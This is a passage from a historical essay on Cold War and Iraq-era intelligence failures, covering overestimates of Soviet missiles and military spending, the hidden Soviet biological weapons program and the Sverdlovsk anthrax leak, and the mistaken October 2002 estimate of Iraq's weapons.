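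The agencies also thought Soviet silos were much stronger than they were. American targeting data implied that the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. According to the Soviet records, none could withstand more than 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. The overestimate made it look as though many more Soviet than American missiles would survive a nuclear exchange.

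Even if the mistaken figures had been right, a Soviet attack would have been extremely risky. Fewer than a quarter of American strategic warheads were in Minuteman silos, and most of the rest were on submarines and bombers. Kistiakowsky pointed out that a president would have had almost half an hour to launch the Minutemen before the Soviet warheads arrived, and that the first explosions might destroy warheads arriving later. Those who feared a "window of vulnerability" replied that the surviving American weapons were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so the president could only attack cities, and would not dare to because the Soviets could then destroy American ones. Their argument assumed that Soviet leaders would risk their country's survival on the president's restraint after killing a great many Americans.

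### The 1983 revision of Soviet spending

In April 1981 a CIA survey described a steady military build-up of more than two decades, which by then took more than an eighth of Soviet national output. Since 1976 the agency had estimated that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 its analysts found that the true rate had been about 2 percent, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. The CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983. Over seven years, annual growth of 4.5 percent would raise spending by 36 percent, compared with 15 percent at an annual rate of 2 percent.

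The revision concerned the growth of Soviet military spending, not its level, which was still very high. Garthoff writes that Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, had been using the old figures to argue for a larger American defense budget and stopped mentioning the subject.

The agencies also overestimated how quickly the Soviets would replace their weapons. In 1975 they forecast that more than 90 percent of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers would be new by 1985, but the actual figure was less than 60 percent. When the CIA evaluated its forecasts in 1989, it found the same kind of error in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. The analysts had failed to predict the rapid deployments of the late 1960s and then used them as a guide for later forecasts, but the Soviets never built that fast again.

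### Arms control and the American build-up

In 1972 the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These restricted ABMs and froze the number of missile launchers, but did not limit MIRVs. The launcher freeze is one reason the later launcher forecasts were accurate. SALT II, signed in June 1979, would have allowed each side 2,250 launchers and bombers, including 820 ICBMs with MIRVs, and required the Soviets to scrap about 270 launchers.

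Opponents argued that 820 such missiles were enough to destroy the Minuteman force. They included the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobbying group that some of Team B's advocates helped found in 1976. Kistiakowsky answered that without the treaty the Soviets would keep the 270 launchers and could add warheads freely. President Carter tried to win over doubtful senators with a larger military budget and support for the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, he asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote.

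Between 1980 and 1985, under Carter and then Ronald Reagan, the American defense budget grew by about half after inflation. Podvig connects the window of vulnerability to the MX, to the more accurate Trident II submarine missile and eventually to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. The invasion of Afghanistan and the actual growth of Soviet forces would have produced much of the American build-up even without the mistaken estimates.

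The influence of the accuracy estimates is clearest in plans for the MX missile, which planners had meant to move around or hide because they thought fixed silos were no longer safe. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, still using the old accuracy figures, concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible because American submarines and bombers would survive. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. The next estimates moved the projected date of the danger to those silos to the early 1990s.

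Soviet leaders meanwhile showed no sign of feeling superior. In 1981 their intelligence services went on unprecedented alert for a surprise American attack, and their alarm peaked in late 1983.

### Did the Soviet Union react to the United States?

In a September 1967 speech, printed in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He argued that if the United States built a large missile defense, the Soviets would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. On this view, American restraint could slow the arms race. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, told Congress the opposite in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) defends Brown's position, partly with interviews of former officials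 who had worked on American nuclear programs.

The Soviet build-up of the 1960s supports McNamara. The 1972 estimate judged that Soviet leaders had seen how far behind they were and set out to achieve at least rough parity. The United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. The Soviet Union was catching up with an American force that had been built partly because of the missile gap.

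The Pentagon justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet ABMs, most of which never existed. Pentagon officials also saw that MIRVs could attack Soviet missiles, but fear of Soviet ABMs helped win approval for them. The United States deployed MIRVs in 1970. The Soviets followed about five years later, and Americans then worried that Soviet MIRVs would destroy their Minuteman missiles in their silos.

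The Soviet programs of the 1970s fit Brown's view better. Podvig finds that the Soviet Union chose three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to save money on silos. Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no further growth during the decade, while American analysts predicted about 10,000 by 1988. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues cite, concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but that the number of weapons they built depended mainly on their arms industry's need for steady production.

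An older argument for Soviet independence is less convincing. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) points out that Moscow, unlike Washington, spent more on air defense than on strategic offensive forces until the early 1960s. But such spending is a natural response to a large American bomber fleet.

Brown's remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds. When he made it, Soviet spending growth had already slowed, though the CIA had not yet noticed. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967 because MIRVs were a more effective way to add warheads, so it had not simply cut back. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. On the other hand, Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders did not raise the growth rate of their spending for nine years after the mid-1970s, even as the American budget rose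 sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that Soviet spending reacted to American spending.

An official Pentagon history completed in 1981, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every general rule. That finding fits the evidence better than either slogan. American decisions help explain why the Soviets began to build in the 1960s, but they do not explain well how much the Soviets built in the 1970s.

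The analysts of the 1960s had themselves relied on a version of the action-reaction theory. In 1966 they expected Soviet leaders to limit their missile force so that the United States would not respond by building more. Ten years later the CIA's reviewers concluded that the Soviets had continued their build-up without much concern about the American response.

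## 1972 to 1992: the Soviet biological weapons program

American analysts could count Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs, but they could not see what scientists were growing inside laboratories. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause disease. It was already starting to expand its program, which became the largest in history and ran until at least 1992.

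American intelligence received warnings about the Soviet program, including some from credible informants. *Why the United States underestimated the Soviet BW threat* (Jaehnig, 2006) mentions these warnings but still calls the program "undetected", as people often do. The press was reporting a suspected violation by 1975, and American officials raised the matter publicly in 1980. Western agencies missed the program's size, the civilian organization that ran much of it, and how far its genetic research had advanced.

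### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already given up its own and was proposing a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) recounts that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with Washington. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification.

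The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections to verify compliance. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet program began in 1928. By the late 1960s, Soviet military leaders were losing interest in it because they had nuclear weapons, according to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Scientists revived it. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West under Trofim Lysenko, a regime favorite who rejected genetics altogether. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good Kremlin connections, and several colleagues told the leadership that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet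 Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls this playing "the military card", since it was also a way to get money for modern biology.

Leitenberg dates the leadership's approval of the program to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas says only that it came between 1969 and 1971, because the Russian government still keeps the documents secret. When the treaty took effect, a Soviet diplomat declared that his country had no biological weapons.

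### Biopreparat

In 1973 a secret decree created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Many of its plants made ordinary medicines and veterinary products, some for export. A directorate of the Ministry of Defense paid for Biopreparat's weapons work and supplied most of its staff. The military also kept its own older institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Other institutes in the program belonged to the ministries of health and agriculture and to the Academy of Sciences.

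Biopreparat had one cover story for outsiders and another for many of its own staff, according to lecture slides from CISSM, the University of Maryland center where Leitenberg works. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work was civilian, to make the story believable. Staff with a low clearance were told that they were working on defenses against an American attack. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Others may well have guessed. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the program, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

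Estimates of the program's size vary with what people count. Smithson gives about 65,000 staff at 40 to 50 sites, including roughly 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the Ministry of Defense and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50 sites for the whole program, but the CISSM slides list about 45 for Biopreparat alone. Some of these were factories that would have switched to making weapons only if war was approaching. The staff figures depend heavily on the account of one defector, Ken Alibek, and must include many people who had been told their work was defensive.

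### What Western agencies suspected

The Americans had clues long before the treaty. Captured German files identified the Aral Sea island as a biological test site, and photographs from 1957 showed a guarded military installation there. But in 1965 American analysts declined to classify it as a test site, partly because its test grids did not look like those at the American and Soviet proving grounds they already knew.

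The table shows what the agencies thought in secret and what the public heard. Smithson and *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) together describe most of the secret reports.

| Date | In secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | An NIE finds a Soviet research program and some ability to retaliate in kind | Nixon renounces American biological weapons |
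| 1975–1976 | Evidence is thin | A British newspaper reports a suspected treaty violation, and later six suspect plants |
| October 1979 | The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency report rumors of an accident in Sverdlovsk | A Russian émigré newspaper reports a germ accident |
| March 1980 | An interagency committee sees a "high probability" of an active weapons program in Sverdlovsk | The State Department raises the possibility of a violation |
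| 1982 | A special NIE concludes that the Soviets developed toxins for use in Southeast Asia | The State Department publishes the same charge |
| 1986 | Analysts suspect at least seven military sites and some genetic engineering | The Defense Intelligence Agency publishes a booklet on the Soviet program |
| 1990 | A defector has described Biopreparat | The American and British governments protest privately |

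Leitenberg and Zilinskas published the standard history of the program in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes their verdict that American intelligence was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s.

The fullest public accusation was the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). The agency correctly reported that offensive work had not decreased since the treaty took effect and that the scale of Soviet activity was far too large for defense. It also correctly warned that the Ministry of Defense was using genetic engineering to make microbes that could resist antibiotics and American vaccines.

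But the agency misunderstood how the Soviets had organized the work. Its section on the subject described the army's Chemical Troops and did not mention Biopreparat. The military was paying for and directing a large part of Soviet civilian biotechnology research, but the agency attributed the field's growth since 1974 to real needs in farming and medicine and thought the military was borrowing the results.

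Many officials did not believe even the accurate claims. Doug MacEachin, who was in charge of arms control at the CIA, later said the 1980s estimates had little credibility because "they went beyond the evidence too many times".

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in southern Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a livestock disease that can kill people who inhale its spores. At least 68 died. They were just downwind of Compound 19, a military laboratory that American analysts had long suspected of working on biological weapons.

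The first American reports, in October 1979, relied on émigrés' rumors of 40 to 60 deaths, and the CIA treated a laboratory accident as only one possible explanation. Analysts then reexamined satellite photographs and intercepted messages from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit by the Soviet defense minister. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the laboratory and concluded that the weapons program there was probably still active. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence to conclude that production was continuing.

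The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (Beecher, 1980) reported that the Carter administration decided within days to reject this explanation. But the explanation had some plausibility, since anthrax was common in the area and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people.

The American account also had trouble explaining why people went on dying for nearly two months, since analysts thought inhaled anthrax would kill within days. They supposed that the later victims had eaten meat contaminated by the same accident. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. Meselson saw no sign of intestinal anthrax, which infected meat should have caused, and began to doubt the agency's sources, who were mostly passing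 on what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their autopsy data in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

Matthew Meselson kept asking for a proper investigation of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and in 1992 and 1993 the Russians let him lead one. Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Researchers had rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that the disease could take weeks to appear, so a single release could explain the late deaths without any contaminated meat.

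*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and his colleagues in *Science*, established that the anthrax came from a military laboratory. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which followed the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

The agencies had been right about the source since early 1980 but wrong about several details. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported hundreds of deaths and a probable explosion. According to people who had worked in the program, maintenance staff had caused the release by failing to replace a filter. The agency's upper estimate of how much anthrax escaped was at least 10,000 times Meselson's, and American weapons experts still think his figure is far too low. A very small release could have come from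 defensive research, which the treaty allowed, so the study could show that the anthrax came from a military laboratory but not that the laboratory was making weapons.

Meselson's mistake was understandable. He noticed a real error about the meat in the American account and concluded that the rest of the account was unreliable too.

### Yellow rain

In the same years the United States made another accusation that appears to have been false. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia described attacks with a yellow substance that made people ill. In February 1982 a special NIE concluded that the Soviet Union had developed fungal toxins and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces, and that attacks with them had killed thousands of people since 1976. The administration repeated the charge publicly for years, including in the 1986 booklet.

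Later investigations did not support the toxin claim. Meselson, who took part in some of them, and several colleagues argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The CISSM slides state flatly that the Soviet program never produced such toxins. The estimate also covered chemical attacks by Soviet forces in Afghanistan, which are a separate question.

The false yellow rain charge made the true accusation about Sverdlovsk harder to believe. The same agencies made both accusations, often in the same documents, and could show the public little of their evidence for either. Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. The charge also complicates any simple claim that Washington underestimated Soviet biological weapons, because in 1982 Washington was overestimating what the Soviets had used while underestimating what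 they were developing.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of nominally civilian institutes that were genetically altering pathogens for use as weapons, a purpose that photographs of the buildings had never shown. The British passed his account to Washington.

The defection alarmed the Kremlin. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes some of the documents that followed. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet statements, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

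On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest about the program. The Soviets prepared a written denial, and Alibek, then the deputy director of Biopreparat, took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew the whole denial was false. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders or diplomats pressed Moscow to close the program, without success.

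American and British experts were allowed to visit some sites. They toured the first in January 1991 and had seen seven by 1994. The visits made them more suspicious. Soviet staff had hidden equipment and memorized cover stories, but the experts still saw chambers for testing explosive devices, and safety barriers much stronger than the work their hosts described would have needed.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the violation. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were correct and that the outbreak had come from an accident at a weapons installation. He repeated this publicly that spring and ordered the program closed. In September Russia formally acknowledged that offensive work had continued until March 1992. These admissions established that the purpose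 of the work was weapons, which the study of the outbreak could not determine.

Alibek defected later that year. Pasechnik had known mainly his own institute and its neighbors, but Alibek had helped run all of Biopreparat. Even so, the first Americans to question him were more interested in counting weapons than in the genetic work. One army scientist called his account of the genetic work "sheer fantasy", and others could not see why anyone would want to make an already deadly disease worse. Smithson reports that officials began to take him seriously only after a veteran of the old American program joined the interviews.

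Alibek may have overstated parts of the program. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the Soviets produced, although Americans who later visited a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, were astonished by its capacity. Accounts based on his memoir also describe a plan to load the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, with biological warheads. Leitenberg found no evidence that such a weapon existed, and the CISSM slides note that Alibek did not mention it in his official interviews. Without such a missile, Soviet biological weapons could have reached Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, finds it hard to believe that so large a program had so few ways to deliver its weapons, which is a reason to keep looking but not evidence that the SS-18 warheads existed.

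### Why the estimates were too low

In *Under the Microscope*, Zabrocka (2013) blames the underestimate mainly on the dual-use nature of biological research. Zabrocka treats low priority and mirror-imaging as secondary causes that did harm because the evidence was so uncertain.

The agencies could not prove their case because photographs were very unlikely to reveal a disguised plant. For the same reason, finding nothing in them hardly lowered the probability of a hidden program. The suspected German bomb program and Soviet missiles should have left far more visible signs, so finding none was stronger evidence that they did not exist.

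The estimates were too low rather than too high because of what American officials thought Soviet leaders wanted. Ambiguous evidence does not explain the direction of the error, since analysts could not see Soviet missile production in 1960 either, and they assumed it was enormous. Officials expected Moscow to want a large missile force, but they did not expect a country with nuclear weapons to want biological ones, which the United States had just given up. The disbelief that met Alibek shows that this attitude persisted even after defectors had described the program.

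In 1969, the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable. Smithson calls this "far off the mark", but her evidence is mainly Soviet war plans from the late 1980s, and she also writes that Soviet commanders had cooled towards these weapons by the late 1960s. The estimate may have been roughly right at the time. The larger failure was keeping the same assumption after Soviet policy changed.

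It is easier to show that American intelligence gave the program low priority after its discovery than before. Serguei Popov, who had done some of the most advanced Soviet genetic work, said that American intelligence did not interview him until eight years after he arrived in the United States. The neglect may also have had an institutional cause. The Air Force could use a bomber or missile gap to ask for more bombers and missiles, but after 1969 no American service had a biological arsenal to expand.

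### The Soviet belief in an American program

Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States was secretly running its own biological weapons program. KGB officers gave briefings on the American threat, but according to the CISSM slides they never presented evidence. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, repeated the charge in a memorandum to Mikhail Gorbachev.

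The charge was false, but Americans had helped to spread it. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by midyear. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the operation's planners had been too clever.

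Historians disagree about how much harm the operation did, and Leitenberg seems to have changed his mind. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake". They wrote that it might have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had found no mention of it in Central Committee papers, and his interviews with former officials and scientists supported this conclusion.

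This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Zilinskas points out that the records of the decision are still secret, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership had reached it. The false messages could also have had some influence, since they stopped only months before the approval, which Leitenberg dates to the end of 1971.

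Still, the expansion is easy to explain without the deception, because the scientists wanted money for genetics and the American withdrawal gave the Soviet Union a chance to get ahead. If Soviet leaders believed the false messages, the expansion fits the spiral model, in which each side arms out of fear. If they did not, they responded to American restraint by seeking an advantage, as the deterrence model predicts. Soviet intelligence failed for two decades to find a site for the supposed American program, but the official position did not change. After a Soviet team visited American facilities in December 1991, military leaders asked Alibek and other senior scientists for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the Soviet program.

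### What the underestimate cost

Carus suggests that the Soviet violation may have been the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. Better intelligence might not have prevented it. If Washington had known in 1971 what Moscow was planning, it might have insisted on inspections or refused to sign. The Soviet Union would probably have rejected inspections, and without a treaty it could have built the same weapons legally. Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons also made sense whatever the Soviets did, because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

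Earlier discovery might not have ended the program. In 1990 and 1991 the American and British governments had an excellent source and pressed Soviet leaders repeatedly, but the program outlasted the Soviet Union. The two governments were reluctant to push too hard because Gorbachev was losing control of the country and they did not want to weaken him further.

The prospect of inspection seems to have influenced Soviet leaders more than accusations did. According to the CISSM slides, the Politburo was discussing destroying its biological stockpiles by November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had led Soviet leaders to expect foreign inspectors. However, they planned to keep the research and the production capacity, and the military delayed destroying the stockpiles until about 1989.

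The underestimate probably did more harm to Western defenses. NATO troops and European civilians might have faced diseases altered to defeat standard vaccines and antibiotics, and until 1989 their governments had little idea how advanced that work was. The Soviet Union never used the weapons, so those defenses were never tested against them. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested the genetically altered strains, but according to Leitenberg the country's stockpiles still held only natural ones.

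Russia later went back to denying that an offensive program had ever existed. Talks on opening its military laboratories failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories remain closed to foreign inspectors. The treaty still has no inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to create one.

The discovery of the Soviet program also contributed to a reaction in the other direction, the alarm about biological weapons that grew in the United States during the 1990s. The foreword to Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) lists it as one of four causes of that alarm. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the government committed almost $30 billion within four years to defending against biological terrorism, with hardly any analysis of how likely such attacks were.

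## 1981 to 2004: Iraq, underestimated before 1991 and overestimated before 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence agencies missed most of a large Iraqi program to build an atomic bomb. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that, in the view of most agencies, it was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear program. The first mistake helped cause the second, because analysts whom Iraq had deceived before 1991 were determined not to underestimate it again.

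### The bombing of Osirak

In the 1970s Iraq bought two research reactors from France for a complex known as Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use them to make plutonium for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the main reactor. Iraq was not close to a bomb, although the raid has a reputation as a success. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, was monitoring the site. Jeffrey Fields of USC Dornsife says that France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it saw signs of weapons work.

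According to Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979, decided in response to spend more on the nuclear program and to hide it. He told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies. That ruled out plutonium and large-scale centrifuges, so the scientists concentrated on electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to sort uranium-235 from heavier uranium. The Manhattan Project had used this method and then dropped it as wasteful, which may be one reason nobody was looking for it. Iraq first separated uranium this way in January 1986, and in 1987 it set up a group to design the bomb.

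*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) concludes that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret nuclear weapons program, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Saddam already had the ambition. In 1979 his scientists had heard that he wanted their work to take a more "strategic" direction, which they understood to mean weapons, but they drew up concrete plans only after the raid. The raid also moved the work from a reactor that inspectors visited to buildings that nobody outside Iraq knew about, which made the later underestimate much more likely.

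Israeli intelligence first heard about the secret enrichment program in 1989. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research center where the bomb group worked, but looked only at what Iraq had declared. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold".

In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, and Iraq began an unsuccessful crash effort to build one bomb within six months. When American bombing began in January 1991, the target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Pauly cites two historians of the program who think Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

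### What inspectors found in 1991

The UN ceasefire resolution of April 1991 ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied. The IAEA would check the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the rest.

Iraqi scientists advised declaring everything, but Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the weapons programs, overruled them. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a lecture based on Iraqi and UN documents, recounts that Kamil decided to admit only what foreigners already knew. Within weeks, a team under the American inspector David Kay photographed about 85 trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons program, then admitted to one a few days later.

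In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed thousands of chemical weapons and some biological weapons that it had not declared, along with most of the records of them. This left it largely disarmed, but without the evidence that could have proved it.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to keep its options open, rather than because it feared revealing what it had done. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgment was sensible at the time but nobody seriously reconsidered it afterwards. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, calls the result overlearning. After 1991 analysts were unlikely to miss real weapons work, but they were too ready to see it in ambiguous evidence. They also knew that the Soviet Union, which had hidden its own biological program from the West, had trained the Iraqis in concealment.

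### The October 2002 estimate

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. American intelligence agencies had depended heavily on them for information and did not find adequate replacements. In September 2002, with war already under discussion, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2004) notes that the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to these programs. They produced the 92-page document in less than three weeks.

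The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear program. They expressed moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of mainly American and British experts, searched the country until September 2004. Kay led it first, and Charles Duelfer, another former UN inspector, took over in 2004. The table compares the estimate with the Iraq Survey Group's *Final Report* (2004) and other postwar evidence.

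| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Recorded dissent | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Restarted in about December 1998 | State Department | Not restarted, and the ability to rebuild it had declined since 1991 |
| Aluminum tubes | For uranium centrifuges | State and Energy Departments | For artillery rockets |
| Uranium from Africa | Iraq was "vigorously trying" to buy it | State Department | No evidence of attempts after 1991 |
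| Biological weapons | Some in stock, and mobile factories | None | No stocks or mobile factories |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons | None | Stocks destroyed in 1991, except for a few old munitions |
| Missiles | Some over the 150-kilometer limit, and up to a few dozen hidden Scuds | None | Some over the limit, but no Scuds |

Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were meant to be rotors for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. About 25,000 centrifuges of that size could have enriched enough uranium for two bombs a year. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to the job. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and thought they were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis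 tested the tubes and how little they did to keep the purchases secret.

Jervis explains how the better-informed view lost. The CIA's lead analyst, who had worked in the enrichment industry, concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges as soon as he gained access to them. His superiors sent this conclusion to the president before other agencies could examine the evidence. Because the Army's experts on ground weapons had missed the Italian rocket that Iraq was copying, they then said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The CIA and the Energy Department had argued about centrifuges for a decade, and the committee that should have settled the matter never ruled on it. George Tenet, the CIA's director, apparently did not know about the dispute until his staff were writing the estimate. The very precise specifications that had made the tubes look suspicious were meant to make up for other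 faults in the rocket, which Iraqi engineers could not fix without offending the friend of Saddam who ran the project.

**Uranium from Niger.** A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The estimate repeated this but stated that the agencies did not know the status of the deal. The State Department called the African reports "highly dubious", partly because Iraq would have expected to be caught. A purchase would have meant little by itself, since Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA checked every year. The claim became famous when President Bush attributed it to British intelligence in his January 2003 State of the Union address. A letter that seemed to support the claim was forged, but British intelligence says it had other evidence and still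 believes the claim.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. Jervis's interviews suggest that the department's analysts may have believed the uranium reports, because a technical failure kept them from receiving a CIA cable that discredited the reports. If so, they reached the same conclusion as most other agencies for a different reason, since those agencies relied on the tubes and put little faith in the uranium reports. The State Department doubted both, and found that the remaining evidence did not amount to "a compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons program.

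**Mobile laboratories.** According to the estimate, Iraq had mobile factories that could make as much biological agent in three to six months as the country had made in all the years before the Gulf War. The claim depended mostly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, saying incorrectly that he spoke no English and disliked Americans. One American met him once and came away doubtful. American analysts read only the Defense Intelligence Agency's summaries of German summaries.

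The CIA's spy service, which was best at spotting fabricators, did not start checking Curveball until late 2002. Some of its officers thought the analysts should judge him by whether his story fit the other evidence, but many analysts did not realize they were expected to. The method was also circular, because his reports seemed reliable when they matched what analysts already believed, and then strengthened that belief. His reports even made chemical weapons analysts more confident. When aerial or satellite photographs appeared to contradict one of his main claims, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception.

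**Chemical stocks.** In the estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons, but they put the stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, much of it made in the past year. Secret reports said that Iraq had bought chemicals and equipment suitable for making such weapons, but these also had civilian uses, and Iraq had a legitimate chemical industry. At suspect sites, analysts also saw more tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons. A presidential commission later pointed out that satellites had started photographing those sites more often, so analysts might have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures.

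The agencies released a public version the same month, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret estimate begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programs. The public version dropped the words "We judge that" and left out the State Department's dissent.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

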